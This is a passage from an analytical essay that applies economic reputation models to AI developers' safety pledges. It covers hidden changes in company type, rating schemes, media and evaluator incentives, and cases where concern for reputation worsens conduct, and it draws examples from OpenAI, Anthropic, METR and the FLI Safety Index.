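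Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out that the opposite policy, forgetting loan defaults and keeping repayments forever, would make the market in their model collapse. Other economists have recommended that policy, but much of the earlier work is about how records affect a borrower's effort. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's main model instead takes quality as given and is about whether lenders will keep trying out people they know little about. Their conclusions still hold when sellers can influence their own quality, although fewer policies then keep the market going. They also cite several empirical studies in which removing bankruptcy flags or changing how long records last significantly affected access to credit.

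For AI developers, the case for remembering breaches for a long time is stronger than the case for eventually deleting them. A customer who avoids a developer because of an old breach learns less about its current conduct, but employees, evaluators and other customers keep producing evidence. The advice to delete old good records applies better to them. A thorough safety test from four model generations ago is weak evidence of whether the developer would run one today, and it can make a newer company with no record look worse.

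### Who forgets in AI?

New recruits and ordinary users probably have the shortest memories, since many were paying little attention when a developer made its earlier promises. Legislators may forget when their staff leave. Rival developers, specialist researchers and long-serving officials are more likely to remember a breach from ten generations ago.

An archive or a public list of pledges and outcomes can give the first group access to what the second remembers. In the cycle above, raising *K* from 3 to 10 would leave an opportunistic developer with a clean record in only one generation out of 2,047, instead of one out of 15, so newcomers would rarely trust it just before a breach. But it would still keep only about half its pledges, and its average payoff following a breach would fall only from 1.85 to 1.78. The longer record would therefore make people who can choose whether to deal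 with the developer much safer, but would do little for people who are harmed by its breaches and have no such choice.

Archives may do more good by making records hard to erase. A developer can change a policy on its own website in minutes, but it can't easily remove copies that other people hold. Dates also show how old the developer's record is and where it has gaps.

A list of pledges can also make checking much easier, which matters if observers would otherwise not check at all. A recruit is unlikely to compare five versions of a safety policy herself, but she might read a one-page summary of what changed. Someone still has to maintain that summary after the news coverage ends, when few people are asking for it and an opportunistic developer has the most to gain if it isn't there.

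## Can changes inside a company keep its reputation alive?

A developer's safety record can go out of date. AI companies replace executives, take on investors and lose researchers, and outsiders may not notice when such a change makes a committed developer opportunistic, or the reverse. Similarly, diners who get a bad meal at a restaurant they have liked for years may suspect that the chef has left, which would make their earlier meals a poor guide to the next one.

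Hidden changes in a developer's type can help sustain its reputation, although Mailath and Samuelson point out that one might expect them to make reputations even shorter-lived. Observers can never be sure that the developer is still what it was, so it has to keep proving itself. Hidden change is one source of the renewed uncertainty that, according to Cripps and colleagues, a lasting reputation needs.

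### A belief that never settles

Let *r* now be the chance that a developer's type is drawn afresh between one generation and the next, and let *m* be the share of committed developers among the replacements. After each report, observers revise the reputation by Bayes' rule as before, and then allow for a change they may have missed:

next reputation = (1 − *r*) × revised reputation + *r* × *m*

Suppose *r* is 10% and *m* is 30%. Suppose also that reports are clean 90% of the time after a kept pledge and 50% of the time after a broken one, and that observers expect an opportunistic developer to break every pledge. A clean report then raises a reputation of 60% to 73%, and the possibility of a change lowers it to 69%.

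If the developer starts at 20%, its reputation stays between about 4% and about 85%, however many clean or bad reports it gets. From 85%, one bad report lowers the reputation to 51%, and a second lowers it to 18%. A developer at 4% needs five clean reports in a row to get back above 50%.

If types were fixed, 20 clean reports would raise observers' confidence in the same developer from 20% to 99.997%, and one bad report would then lower it only to 99.98%. Observers would have practically stopped learning by that point, whereas they never stop if the developer's type can change without their seeing it.

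### Betrayal and recovery

Hidden changes inside a company undermine the threat of permanent distrust, even when observers see every breach. Suppose observers expected a developer that had broken one pledge to break all the others too. If it then kept one, they would conclude that a committed type had replaced the opportunist, and its reputation would jump from 3% to 93%. An exposed opportunist could therefore win back its customers by keeping a single pledge, so exposure would hardly deter it.

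In Phelan's (2006) model, from *Public trust and government betrayal*, households decide whether to produce goods, which a trustworthy government will tax at a fixed rate and an opportunistic one may confiscate. The government's type occasionally changes without the households noticing. An opportunistic government has to behave unpredictably while it rebuilds trust. If it always confiscated, a good reputation would be too easy to earn. If it always behaved well, households would trust it whatever its record, so it could confiscate without losing their trust.

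The running game produces the same pattern if breaking the pledge while trusted earns 4 instead of 3, as in the limited-memory cycle. The table keeps *r* at 10%, *m* at 30% and the discount factor at 0.9, and assumes that the people in charge don't care what happens after they are replaced.

| Kept pledges since the latest breach | Reputation | How often observers trust the developer | Overall chance that it breaks its next pledge |
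|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 68% | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 36% | 97% | 50% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| 5 or more | 93% | 100% | 7% |

Trust returns gradually, and a developer with a recent breach is more likely to break a commitment than one with a long clean record. Phelan sees the same features in countries that break their promises to investors and taxpayers. Unlike observers in the limited-memory cycle, the observers in this table remember every breach, but they forgive old ones because the developer responsible may no longer be in charge.

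Phelan's result holds no matter how unlikely a change of type is, as long as everyone's behaviour depends only on the current reputation. Hidden change prevents a reputation from fading to nothing when reports are noisy, but it brings back betrayal when every breach is visible.

### Working to be told apart

An opportunistic developer in these models profits by passing for a committed one. Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001) starts from the opposite motive. Its market has no committed firms, only competent ones, which choose between high and low effort, and inept ones, which can only manage low effort. A competent firm works hard so that customers won't mistake it for an inept one. The AI equivalent of an inept firm is a developer that can't contain its AI systems however much it wants to.

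If firms never change type, a competent firm that builds a strong reputation loses its reason to work hard. Mailath and Samuelson's survey proves this for a case in which one clean report and one bad report cancel out. If a developer works hard at some level of reputation, it must also work hard at the next level up. If it slacked there, its reports would look like an inept developer's, its reputation would stop moving and customers would pay the lowest price, so it would have no reason to reach that level. By the same argument, it must work hard at every higher level, including those where customers are so sure of its competence that 50 bad reports would barely matter. But at those levels it would do better to slack. The only consistent outcome is that it never works hard.

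Hidden replacement can fix this. Using the earlier numbers, but with 30% of replacements now competent, a clean report always leaves the developer's reputation at least five percentage points higher than a bad one would, so the developer always has something to gain from working. Mailath and Samuelson show that a competent firm can then work hard in every period if the cost of effort is low enough. In this example, however, their proof covers only effort that costs less than about 0.7% of what a good outcome is worth to the customer. More costly effort might still be worthwhile, but the proof doesn't establish that. Safety work that delays a model by weeks presumably costs far more than this limit.

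The individuals inside a company have reputations of their own. In Holmstrom (1999), *Managerial Incentive Problems*, nobody knows how able a manager is, including the manager, and employers set his wage according to what they infer from his performance. He works harder than his contract requires because a poor result would make him look less able. This extra effort fades as employers learn his ability. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, later fixed some errors in the mathematics, which left the results qualitatively the same.)

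In Holmstrom's model, a manager earns more as soon as employers think he is able, even if they expect no effort from him, but in Mailath and Samuelson's, a competent firm earns more only if customers also expect it to use its competence. An AI company's head of safety might be in both positions, because she can take a reputation for ability to her next job, but customers benefit from her ability only while the company lets her use it.

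### How patient would the developer have to be?

If hidden changes stop a reputation from disappearing, a patient developer should always be able to rebuild it. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) calculate a minimum payoff that such a player is guaranteed. This guarantee holds after any history, as does Liu and Skrzypacz's guarantee for limited records.

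The calculation uses the same measure of prediction error as before. If a developer keeps every pledge, observers' average error, with later generations discounted, is at most

(1 − *δ*) × (−ln(*r* × *m*)) − ln(1 − *r*)

Here *δ* is the discount factor. The left-hand part allows for the developer's worst possible starting reputation, *r* × *m*. The right-hand part arises because observers keep suspecting that something has changed. Each generation of distrust requires an error of at least 0.116, so the formula limits how often observers can distrust the developer.

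If *r* is 0.1%, *m* is 30% and *δ* is 0.998, the limit is about 15% of generations in discounted terms. The developer can count on an average payoff of about 1.70, however bad its record is.

When *r* is 10%, though, the right-hand part alone is 0.105. Observers could then distrust even an infinitely patient developer about 91% of the time. Its guaranteed payoff would be only 0.19, compared with the 1 it could earn by breaking every pledge. Ekmekci and colleagues note that their conditions hold when the game is played very frequently. AI developers release a few major models a year, so the guarantee has little practical value for them.

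### Investing in the ability to keep a pledge

In all these models, a developer's type changes by chance. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) lets the firm influence the change by investing. In the simplified version in Mailath and Samuelson's survey, quality stays the same in most periods, but the firm occasionally gets a new draw. The more it has just invested, the more likely the draw is to be good.

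Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of a new draw each generation. Full investment in security and testing then raises its chance of being able to contain its next model by only ten percentage points, but the improvement lasts ten generations on average. An impatient company might reasonably decide that the investment isn't worth the money.

The incentive to invest depends on what sort of news reaches customers. If the only news is good news that a low-quality firm could never produce, firms with poor reputations invest to earn that news, and those with excellent reputations may stop investing. If the only news is bad news that a high-quality firm could never produce, the pattern can reverse. Firms with good reputations then invest to avoid losing them, while those with bad reputations don't invest. Customers expect a firm with a bad reputation not to invest, so the absence of further bad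 news doesn't raise their opinion of it, and it has no reason to start.

The public learns about AI safety mostly from bad news such as escapes and leaks. By analogy with reputation models, a developer with a good reputation would have a strong reason to protect it, while one that had suffered a scandal might stop trying. The disgraced developer could recover its reputation through news that only a well-run developer could generate, such as passing a difficult containment test in front of outsiders. The comparison is loose because careful developers have accidents too.

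### Buying a good name

A reputation can also outlive the people who earned it if they sell the company. *What's in a Name?* (Steven Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which a firm's name is its only asset and customers can't see when the name changes owners. It finds no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names, because customers would then pay extra for anything sold under such a name, and bad firms would want to buy it too.

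Mailath and Samuelson (2001) also predict that a competent firm is most likely to buy a name with an average reputation, which it can improve. Inept firms do better buying a name with either a poor reputation or an excellent one that they can run down. A customer should therefore be rather wary when a new owner takes over a developer with an outstanding safety record. In AI, however, control more often changes while the company keeps its name and most of its staff.

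### Are the changes hidden or public?

These models assume that observers don't see when a replacement happens, which Mailath and Samuelson call a critical assumption. If observers did see it, the reputation would go straight to *m* at each change, and everything they had learned before would become irrelevant. Between changes they would know the type was fixed, so an opportunistic developer's reputation would fade as before.

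None of these papers is about AI developers, and the best-known changes at AI companies fit neither case exactly, because the event is public but its effect on the company's type is hidden. One way to extend the models is to raise *r* for the generation in which the event happens. Suppose observers see a reorganisation and think there is a 40% chance that it has led to a new draw of the type, with *m* still at 30%. The reorganisation then hurts a developer with a good record, whose reputation falls from 80% to 60%, and helps one with a bad record, whose reputation rises from 5% to 15%.

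In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Under its agreement with California's attorney general, the original nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release. On safety and security questions, directors must consider the company's mission and disregard shareholders' returns. If these terms work as written, they raise *m*. If *m* were 60% instead of 30%, the reputation in the example would fall from 80% to only 72%.

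Anyone can read the terms, but the important uncertainty is whether the committee would stop a lucrative release. Observers would learn most about that from a case where it had strong reasons to intervene.

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 has a public date too, but it may affect the company slowly. New shareholders may push for faster releases, executives may start watching the share price, and employees who can sell their shares may find it easier to leave. Some of these changes would alter the developer's payoffs and discount factor without changing its type. An opportunistic developer that kept a pledge because it was profitable may break it when it stops being profitable. Observers would see the same broken pledge whether the developer's type or its incentives had changed.

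Anthropic decided on the six-week delay before the flotation, so the delay is evidence about the company as it was then. If the delay had raised Anthropic's reputation from 50% to 70%, and observers thought there was a 20% chance that the flotation would lead to a new draw at an *m* of 30%, they should have lowered it to 62% once the shares were trading, which would have preserved most of the improvement.

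### When safety staff leave

A resignation in protest can be evidence about a company and also cause further change there. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Observers could infer that an informed insider had lost confidence in the company, but they also had to consider how OpenAI would behave without him.

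Suppose that such a resignation happens in 10% of generations at a committed developer and in 40% at an opportunistic one. By Bayes' rule, it lowers a reputation of 60% to 27%. If there is also a 20% chance that losing these people leads to a new draw of the developer's type, and only 10% of such draws are committed, the reputation falls to 24%. In this example, nearly all of the fall comes from what the resignation reveals about the type the developer already had.

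The 10% and 40% are guesses, and they could easily be the wrong way round. People who would resign over safety tend to join companies that claim to care about it, and a developer that never hired such people can't lose them. Exit agreements that discourage criticism can also hide the reasons for a departure, so that a resignation in protest looks like an ordinary career move. In the month Leike left, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements had allowed it to threaten former employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

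Ordinary turnover is probably closest to what the models assume. If a sixth of a company's staff leave each year, about half will have left after four years, and no single departure will have made the news.

### When observers do the replacing

Sometimes the observers decide who stays. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models voters who see a politician's noisy record and either keep him or replace him with another drawn from the same pool. Good politicians always exert effort, while opportunistic ones value office but dislike effort. The model also applies to a company board that can dismiss its chief executive.

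If effort is easy, records are informative and politicians are patient, even opportunists can work hard in every period. But the same conditions allow bad outcomes in which voters dismiss incumbents with better-than-average reputations, because they expect an opportunist with a good name to exploit it and a newcomer to try harder. If conditions are too poor to keep opportunists working hard permanently, Kartik and colleagues find that in every equilibrium voters eventually elect a good politician and keep them forever, because opportunists sooner or later build up records bad enough to lose them the job.

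For an AI company's board, this suggests that the power to dismiss executives is useful even when the threat of dismissal doesn't work. But the result doesn't show how many bad executives the board would go through first, and a chief executive who can have the board replaced has a power that Kartik and colleagues' politician lacks.

### How much change is too much?

A company's record is useful only if the company still resembles the one that produced it. The table shows how quickly a record loses its usefulness in the running game when *m* is 30%. The middle column gives the highest reputation that an unbroken run of clean reports can produce. The right-hand column shows how long observers would keep trusting a developer that had once proved its commitment beyond doubt, if they learned nothing more about it.

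| Chance of a new draw per generation | Highest possible reputation | Generations for which the proof is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 124 |
| 10% | 85% | 11 |
| 30% | 60% | 3 |
| 50% | 45% | 1 |

At 50%, even a perfect record can't raise the developer's reputation enough for observers to trust it, though the record still contains some information.

The developer's incentives disappear at a similar point. *Reputation and Impermanent Types* (Wiseman, 2006) studies a chain store that may switch between a type that always fights competitors and one that would rather share the market. The store can sustain a reputation for fighting only if its type is persistent enough. If it is, and there are many markets, competitors alternate between periods of entering and periods of staying away. In the original running game, an opportunistic developer won't keep even an ordinary pledge once its effective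 discount factor is below 0.5. If the current management's discount factor is 0.9 before accounting for replacement, that happens when its chance of being replaced is above 44%.

Hidden change also affects the promise to stop building AI if it can't be done safely. A reputation for being willing to stop now drifts towards *m* even when nothing visible happens, instead of lasting indefinitely. With a 10% chance of a new draw per generation, observers who were 90% sure a developer would stop are only 51% sure ten generations later.

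## Can ratings, journalists and outside evaluators sustain a reputation?

Observers also stay uncertain about a developer if an intermediary sees the evidence and passes on only part of it. *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) studies a market in which buyers can't see past signals of a seller's conduct. A central body, such as a shopping site, sees them all and announces one of a limited number of grades in each period. This body therefore chooses what buyers miss, whereas buyers with short memories miss whatever is old. If there is some chance that the seller is committed, the body can design the grades so that the seller expects almost its commitment payoff after any history. If buyers saw every signal, the seller's reputation would eventually disappear, by the theorem of Cripps and colleagues.

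### Why a top grade is worth protecting

Ekmekci's paper is about sites such as eBay, not AI. A simple rating system, which is not from his paper, shows how grades can have this effect in the running game. Suppose 30% of developers are committed, the discount factor is 0.99, and safety reports are clean 90% of the time after a kept pledge and 50% after a broken one. A rating agency reads the reports and publishes only whether each developer is approved or suspended. It suspends an approved developer after one bad report. In each generation it lifts a quarter of the suspensions at random, regardless of the latest reports.

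Observers trust approved developers and distrust suspended ones. A suspended opportunistic developer breaks its pledge because its conduct doesn't affect when it regains approval. An approved one would gain 1 by breaking its pledge, but a breach raises its risk of suspension from 10% to 50%. Suspension lowers its future payoffs by about 2.8 in total, so the expected loss from a breach is about 1.1. That exceeds the gain, so the developer keeps its pledge. An approved developer with 50 clean reports has as much to lose as one with two, because a long clean record brings no benefit beyond approval.

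The developer's reputation also stays at 30% forever. Both types keep their pledges while approved, so the agency suspends both equally often, and observers cannot infer the type from the grade.

However, this rating doesn't depend on doubt about types, so observers could trust an approved developer even if they knew it was opportunistic. The developer earns about 1.7 per generation, slightly less than the 1.75 maximum for a known opportunist with these reports. Ekmekci shows that hiding information can't improve on the attainable payoffs when the seller's type is known.

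The agency can use that uncertainty by adding a gold grade. It promotes one in ten of the approved developers that get a clean report, again at random, and moves a gold developer back to approved after a bad report. The table shows the long-run results if observers see only the current grade.

| Grade | What an opportunistic developer does | Chance that a developer with this grade keeps its pledge | Do observers trust it? |
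|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Breaks its pledge | 60% | Yes |
| Approved | Keeps its pledge | 100% | Yes |
| Suspended | Breaks its pledge | 23% | No |

An opportunistic developer can now expect a payoff of 1.83 to 1.89 per generation, depending on its current grade, which is more than a known opportunist could ever earn. An opportunist with gold would lose about 2.2 by falling back to approved, but a breach raises the chance of that by only 40 percentage points. The expected loss is about 0.9, less than the gain of 1 from breaching, so it breaches. Observers trust gold developers anyway because committed developers keep the grade for longer and make up 60% of those who hold it.

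Observers do worse under this arrangement. Averaged over all developers, they get about 2.35 per generation with the gold grade and 2.51 without it. Anyone who could read the full reports would eventually work out which gold developers were opportunistic and stop trusting them. A customer who had to be 90% sure of a developer would be right to prefer an approved one to a gold one. Ekmekci also constructs ratings that make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off, so it matters a lot whose interests the designer serves.

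An agency couldn't run the gold scheme on public evidence about AI developers, because old system cards and news reports stay online. Even an archive of past grades would reveal which developers are opportunists, since they lose a gold grade five times as fast as committed developers do. The scheme is more realistic for evidence that only an evaluator inside the company sees.

### Journalists and their readers

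Journalists also decide what observers learn, but they want to publish what they find. Several overlapping groups of researchers have modelled journalists' effect on AI developers using evolutionary game theory, where players copy whatever is working for others instead of calculating the best response. In one version, a developer that compares itself with another earning 0.4 more per game switches to the other's strategy about 60% of the time.

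*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models developers who choose whether to make safe or unsafe products. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a careful news source that charges them, or follow a free one that is no more accurate than chance. The key parameters are the cost of safety, the price of careful news and how often that news is right.

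In the main example, a developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product, and careful news is right 90% of the time. If every user relied on that news, a safe product would sell in 90% of encounters and an unsafe one in 10%. Safety would then earn the developer an extra 0.32, so it would pay for any safety measure that cost less than that. In the simulations, where users follow a mixture of strategies, cooperation breaks down when safety costs more than about 0.25 or careful news costs more than about 0.35.

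Even below those limits, developers don't settle into consistently safe conduct. Users who follow careful news make safe development profitable, but once nearly all products are safe, the news isn't worth buying. If a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and the news costs 0.05, she does better to skip the news and adopt every product once about 88% of products are safe. Developers then exploit users' trust by releasing unsafe products, careful news becomes valuable again, and the cycle restarts.

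Some populations never enter the cycle. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6% ended with only unsafe products and no users. In one example, a population that started with 50% safe developers entered the cycle, while one that started with 45% collapsed. Smaller simulated populations, in which players occasionally tried a strategy at random, did escape when everyone was defecting.

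The news sources in that model are fixed. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, let commentators decide whether to investigate, alongside users who either follow their recommendations or never adopt, developers who choose safe or unsafe products, and regulators who may or may not enforce the rules. A commentator who investigates is always right. One who guesses saves the cost but is sometimes wrong. Investigating pays if

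*y* × *p* × (*b* + *w*) > *k*

Here *y* is the share of users who follow recommendations, *p* is the chance that a guess is wrong, *b* is the reputational gain from being right, *w* is the reputational loss from being wrong, and *k* is the cost of an investigation. If everyone follows recommendations, half of all guesses are wrong and *w* is 1, any positive *b* justifies an investigation that costs 0.5, but *b* must exceed 9 to justify one that costs 5.

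Safe development can be stable without a working regulator when commentators investigate developers, provided that investigating is worthwhile for the commentators and a developer earns more from adoption than it spends on safety. It requires more when commentators investigate the regulators instead, because enforcement then has to be worthwhile for the regulators and the punishment for an unsafe product has to exceed the cost of making it safe.

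Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, have users rather than journalists check the developer over repeated rounds. They define trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt and others never do. A third group checks every round and adopts only if the developer behaved safely in the previous one. A fourth starts that way but checks only occasionally after a run of safe rounds. A fifth gives up on a developer after a run of unsafe rounds and then also checks only occasionally. In the main example, a user in the fourth group switches to checking one round in four after three safe rounds, so she averages 4.75 checks over ten rounds instead of ten.

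Those checks have a large effect on developers' payoffs. In the same example, adoption adds 4 to a developer's payoff, making the product safe subtracts 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe product subtracts 0.1. If the user always adopts, the developer earns 3.9 per round with an unsafe product and 3.5 with a safe one. If the user checks, an unsafe product earns only 0.39 per round on average, because she abandons it after the first round.

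An outcome where developers make safe products and everyone adopts them without checking is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. With a smaller penalty, developers behave safely only as long as enough users keep checking. When checking costs little, the simulations move to full safety. At a cost of 0.5 per check, they cycle between safe and unsafe development, and at a cost of 1, users stop adopting and developers stop developing safely. Simulated users who learned by trial and error never completely gave up any strategy, and so kept developers safe at higher checking costs.

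### What imitation leaves out

No one in these models infers a developer's hidden type. When a journalist reports that a product is safe, users learn what the developer is doing now, but the report doesn't change how they will judge the developer next time. Users who relax after three safe rounds do remember the past, but they apply a fixed rule and would relax just as readily if every opportunistic developer behaved well for exactly three rounds. The models also have no committed developers, since any developer may copy a more profitable rival.

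The models are therefore of little use for predicting whether a developer will keep an expensive promise in three years. They are more useful for predicting who will keep checking after a long period of good behaviour. Here their results resemble those of models in which looking up a record takes effort, because in both cases checking that succeeds in keeping behaviour good makes further checking less valuable.

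Imitation also describes the leading AI companies rather poorly. The simulations use populations of 50 or 100 developers, whereas only a handful of companies compete at the frontier, and they plan their moves and negotiate with governments. Another limit, which Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge, is that their model covers only harm to the product's user. Users have much less reason to pay for news about a risk that falls mainly on other people, as catastrophic risks usually do.

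Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) replaced imitation with language models in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and separately of Mistral Large, played a user, a developer and a regulator, with the payoffs written into the prompt. In some games, users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation. In one-round games, this made the GPT-4o players more trusting and more compliant, but it led Mistral Large's users to stop trusting and its developers and regulators to stop cooperating.

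Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among those played by Mistral Large dipped and then recovered. The two models gave opposite results on whether a regulator's reputation helps or hurts, so they are weak evidence of how people or companies would respond. Buscemi and colleagues compare choosing a model to choosing people for an experiment, and warn that the choice profoundly affects the results.

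### What outsiders can see now

The best-known grades for AI developers come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much stricter limits on AI. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent the most extreme risks.

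The index hides very little, unlike Ekmekci's ratings, so anyone who distrusts a grade can check most of the evidence behind it. In the terms of *Trust or Check?*, it makes checking easier, which should help recruits and customers who would never read a safety policy. But it can't reveal a breach that left no public trace, and a company can improve its grade by publishing better documents without changing what it does. The institute also helped to pay for three of the modelling papers above, the two on media and the one with language-model players.

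Evaluators with access to a company's internal data can learn more than those limited to public figures. In July 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used public figures to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers. If researchers had spent half their time writing code and AI multiplied their code output by eight, their total output would, under the simplest formula, be multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Other assumptions gave figures between 2.3 and 2.9. But eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful, for instance if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. METR noted that Anthropic's internal data could settle some of these doubts.

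By November METR had seen internal data. WPXI reports that Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review it and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. This estimate isn't directly comparable to the July one, which was about researchers' output, not the models' progress.

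Outsiders learned something about Anthropic's speed from this that they could hardly have worked out for themselves. The finding was unflattering for a company that was asking the industry to slow down, so a company interested only in its image would have had some reason not to issue the invitation. But no amount of data on its engineers' productivity can settle whether Anthropic would stop if it had to.

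An earlier review addressed a safety claim more directly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) received material that Anthropic hadn't published and reviewed the argument in May. It published two versions of its review, one covering the report as first submitted and another allowing for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. According to METR (2026), an appendix to both sets out the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed between drafts.

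METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no problem with how Anthropic had presented the available evidence, but recommended better internal surveys of how staff use the models, with larger samples and more detailed answer options. The review is more informative to an observer than a grade because it shows which evidence supports the conclusion and how strong that evidence is.

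Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised in September 2026 and OpenAI then agreed to match, would have more access than invited reviewers, who arrive after the company has decided what to ask and when. An evaluator who worked inside the company every day, with an employee's access, might see a manager cancel a test or hear the staff arguing about it. Conclusive evidence of this kind can keep an opportunistic developer honest, even if the evaluator misses most breaches.

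According to thezvi, the companies have delivered only part of this, and the November review shows what an invited team can do but leaves open what a permanent one would find. Neither promise would be worth much if the company could end the arrangement as soon as an evaluator found something serious. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law requiring evaluators with "employee-like access", which would at least stop the company from making that decision itself.

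### Who pays, and who checks the checkers?

METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them in other ways. METR's *Featured Research* page acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model. The page also lists at least four reviews or tests carried out in partnership with Anthropic between October 2025 and May 2026. An evaluator that wants to keep working with a company has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company doesn't pay it.

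In theory, ratings can work even when the rated company pays for them. Vong (2019), in *The Dual Role of Ratings*, shows that a rating scheme designed to extract as much money as possible from the rated company can completely solve the problem of getting it to behave well. The schemes that create the most value for the company and the market together are opaque, so observers again have to accept less information. Vong's result is less reassuring about a rater who quietly improves one grade to keep a client, because it concerns the design of the scheme.

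Evaluators therefore need reputations of their own. In the running example, safety reports were clean 30% of the time after a broken pledge, and two clean reports raised a developer's reputation from 20% to 69%. If there is a 25% chance that the evaluator who writes both reports is captured and will give a clean report whatever it finds, two clean reports raise the developer's reputation only to 40%.

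More clean reports barely raise the developer's reputation, which peaks at about 42% after the third and then falls, because an honest evaluator would probably have issued a bad report by then, even about a committed developer. The reputation never reaches the 50% at which observers would trust the developer, however many clean reports follow. A single bad report would prove that the evaluator was honest and make its earlier clean reports much more convincing. A developer that wants to be believed therefore has reason to want an evaluator with a history of criticising its clients.

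An evaluator can build that history only if outsiders find out when it was wrong. In the model of Balabanova and colleagues, commentators investigate only because they gain from being right and suffer from being wrong. If the truth came out only one time in ten, that gain and loss, *b* and *w*, would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect. Users soon notice if an evaluator has approved an unreliable chatbot, but they may never learn that an evaluator was wrong about a company's willingness to stop, or may learn too late to punish anyone.

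## When does concern for reputation make conduct worse?

In most of the models so far, a developer had to behave better to get a better reputation. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model a market in which a car mechanic's wish to look good destroys all the value of trading with him, even if he is almost certainly honest.

### The honest mechanic

A motorist's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Her payoff is *u* from the right repair and −*w* from the wrong one, where *w* is larger than *u*. If she doesn't hire the mechanic, they both get 0. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as his customer, so if they met only once he would do the right repair. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not what the cars needed.

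Suppose *u* is 1, *w* is 2, and motorists initially think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces the engine in half of the cars he sees, so each replacement in an unbroken run doubles the odds that he is bad. Hiring him makes sense as long as the probability that he is bad is below two-thirds. Seven replacements in a row raise it to 56%. An eighth would raise it to 72%, and nobody would ever hire him again.

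Now suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and the next car really does need a new one. Replacing it earns him 1 today and nothing afterwards. An unnecessary tune-up costs him 2, but a bad mechanic would never do one, so it proves that he is good and brings him 1 from every later customer. At a discount factor of 0.9, those customers are worth 9 to him, so he does the tune-up. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, gives the general condition for the wrong repair to pay, which is a discount factor above

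(*u* + *w*) / (2*u* + *w*)

or 0.75 with these numbers.

The motorist can also work out that after seven replacements, a good mechanic would give her a tune-up and a bad one would give her an engine, whatever her car needed. Either way she has an even chance of the wrong repair and loses 0.5 on average, so she stays away. A seventh replacement would therefore end the mechanic's business, so a good mechanic who has done six would give the next car a tune-up even if it needed an engine. Knowing this, the motorist who arrives after six replacements stays away as well. The same reasoning works back to the first customer, who refuses to hire a mechanic she thinks is 99% likely to be good.

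This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved himself. Without that assumption, the mechanic may find some customers, but his average payoff still falls towards zero as he becomes more patient. Patience gives an honest expert a reason to behave badly here, whereas in the earlier models it gave an opportunist a reason to behave well.

An AI developer could face a similar choice over a precaution that turns out to be useless. Suppose it has pledged to run a slow test before every release, and then discovers that the test detects nothing. It should drop the test and move the staff to more useful work. But an opportunistic developer would drop any precaution that slowed it down, so outsiders can't tell why the test was dropped. A developer that worries about its reputation may therefore keep running the test.

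### What the collapse depends on

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, worked out which other games have this problem. In these games, customers are free to stay away, and when they do, later customers learn nothing about what the seller would have done. Every action that would attract customers also carries some risk of looking like a bad seller's. Letting motorists see whether past repairs worked doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate.

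Incorruptible mechanics, who would do the right repair whatever it did to their reputations, can solve the problem if there are enough of them. With the numbers above, motorists always hire if more than a third of mechanics are incorruptible. When incorruptible and bad mechanics are both rare, the incorruptible ones must far outnumber the bad ones.

AI developers don't fit the first of these conditions well. A developer that loses customers still releases models and has incidents, so its conduct stays partly visible and it can recover. The useless test is therefore more likely than the total collapse of trust. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses are avoidable when everyone has long-run objectives. A regulator that will supervise a developer for years can let it drop a precaution and see what happens, but a customer choosing a supplier for one year gains nothing from that experiment.

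### Promising less than you could

Concern for reputation can also make an honest developer too cautious in what it promises. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020), a firm learns its costs, announces how much effort it will make, and then acts. An honest firm chooses its promises strategically but always keeps them, while an opportunistic firm can promise anything. If customers believe that ambitious promises mostly come from opportunists, an honest firm does better by promising little. Both types then promise low effort and deliver it, customers don't trust the firm, and it earns nothing, however patient it is.

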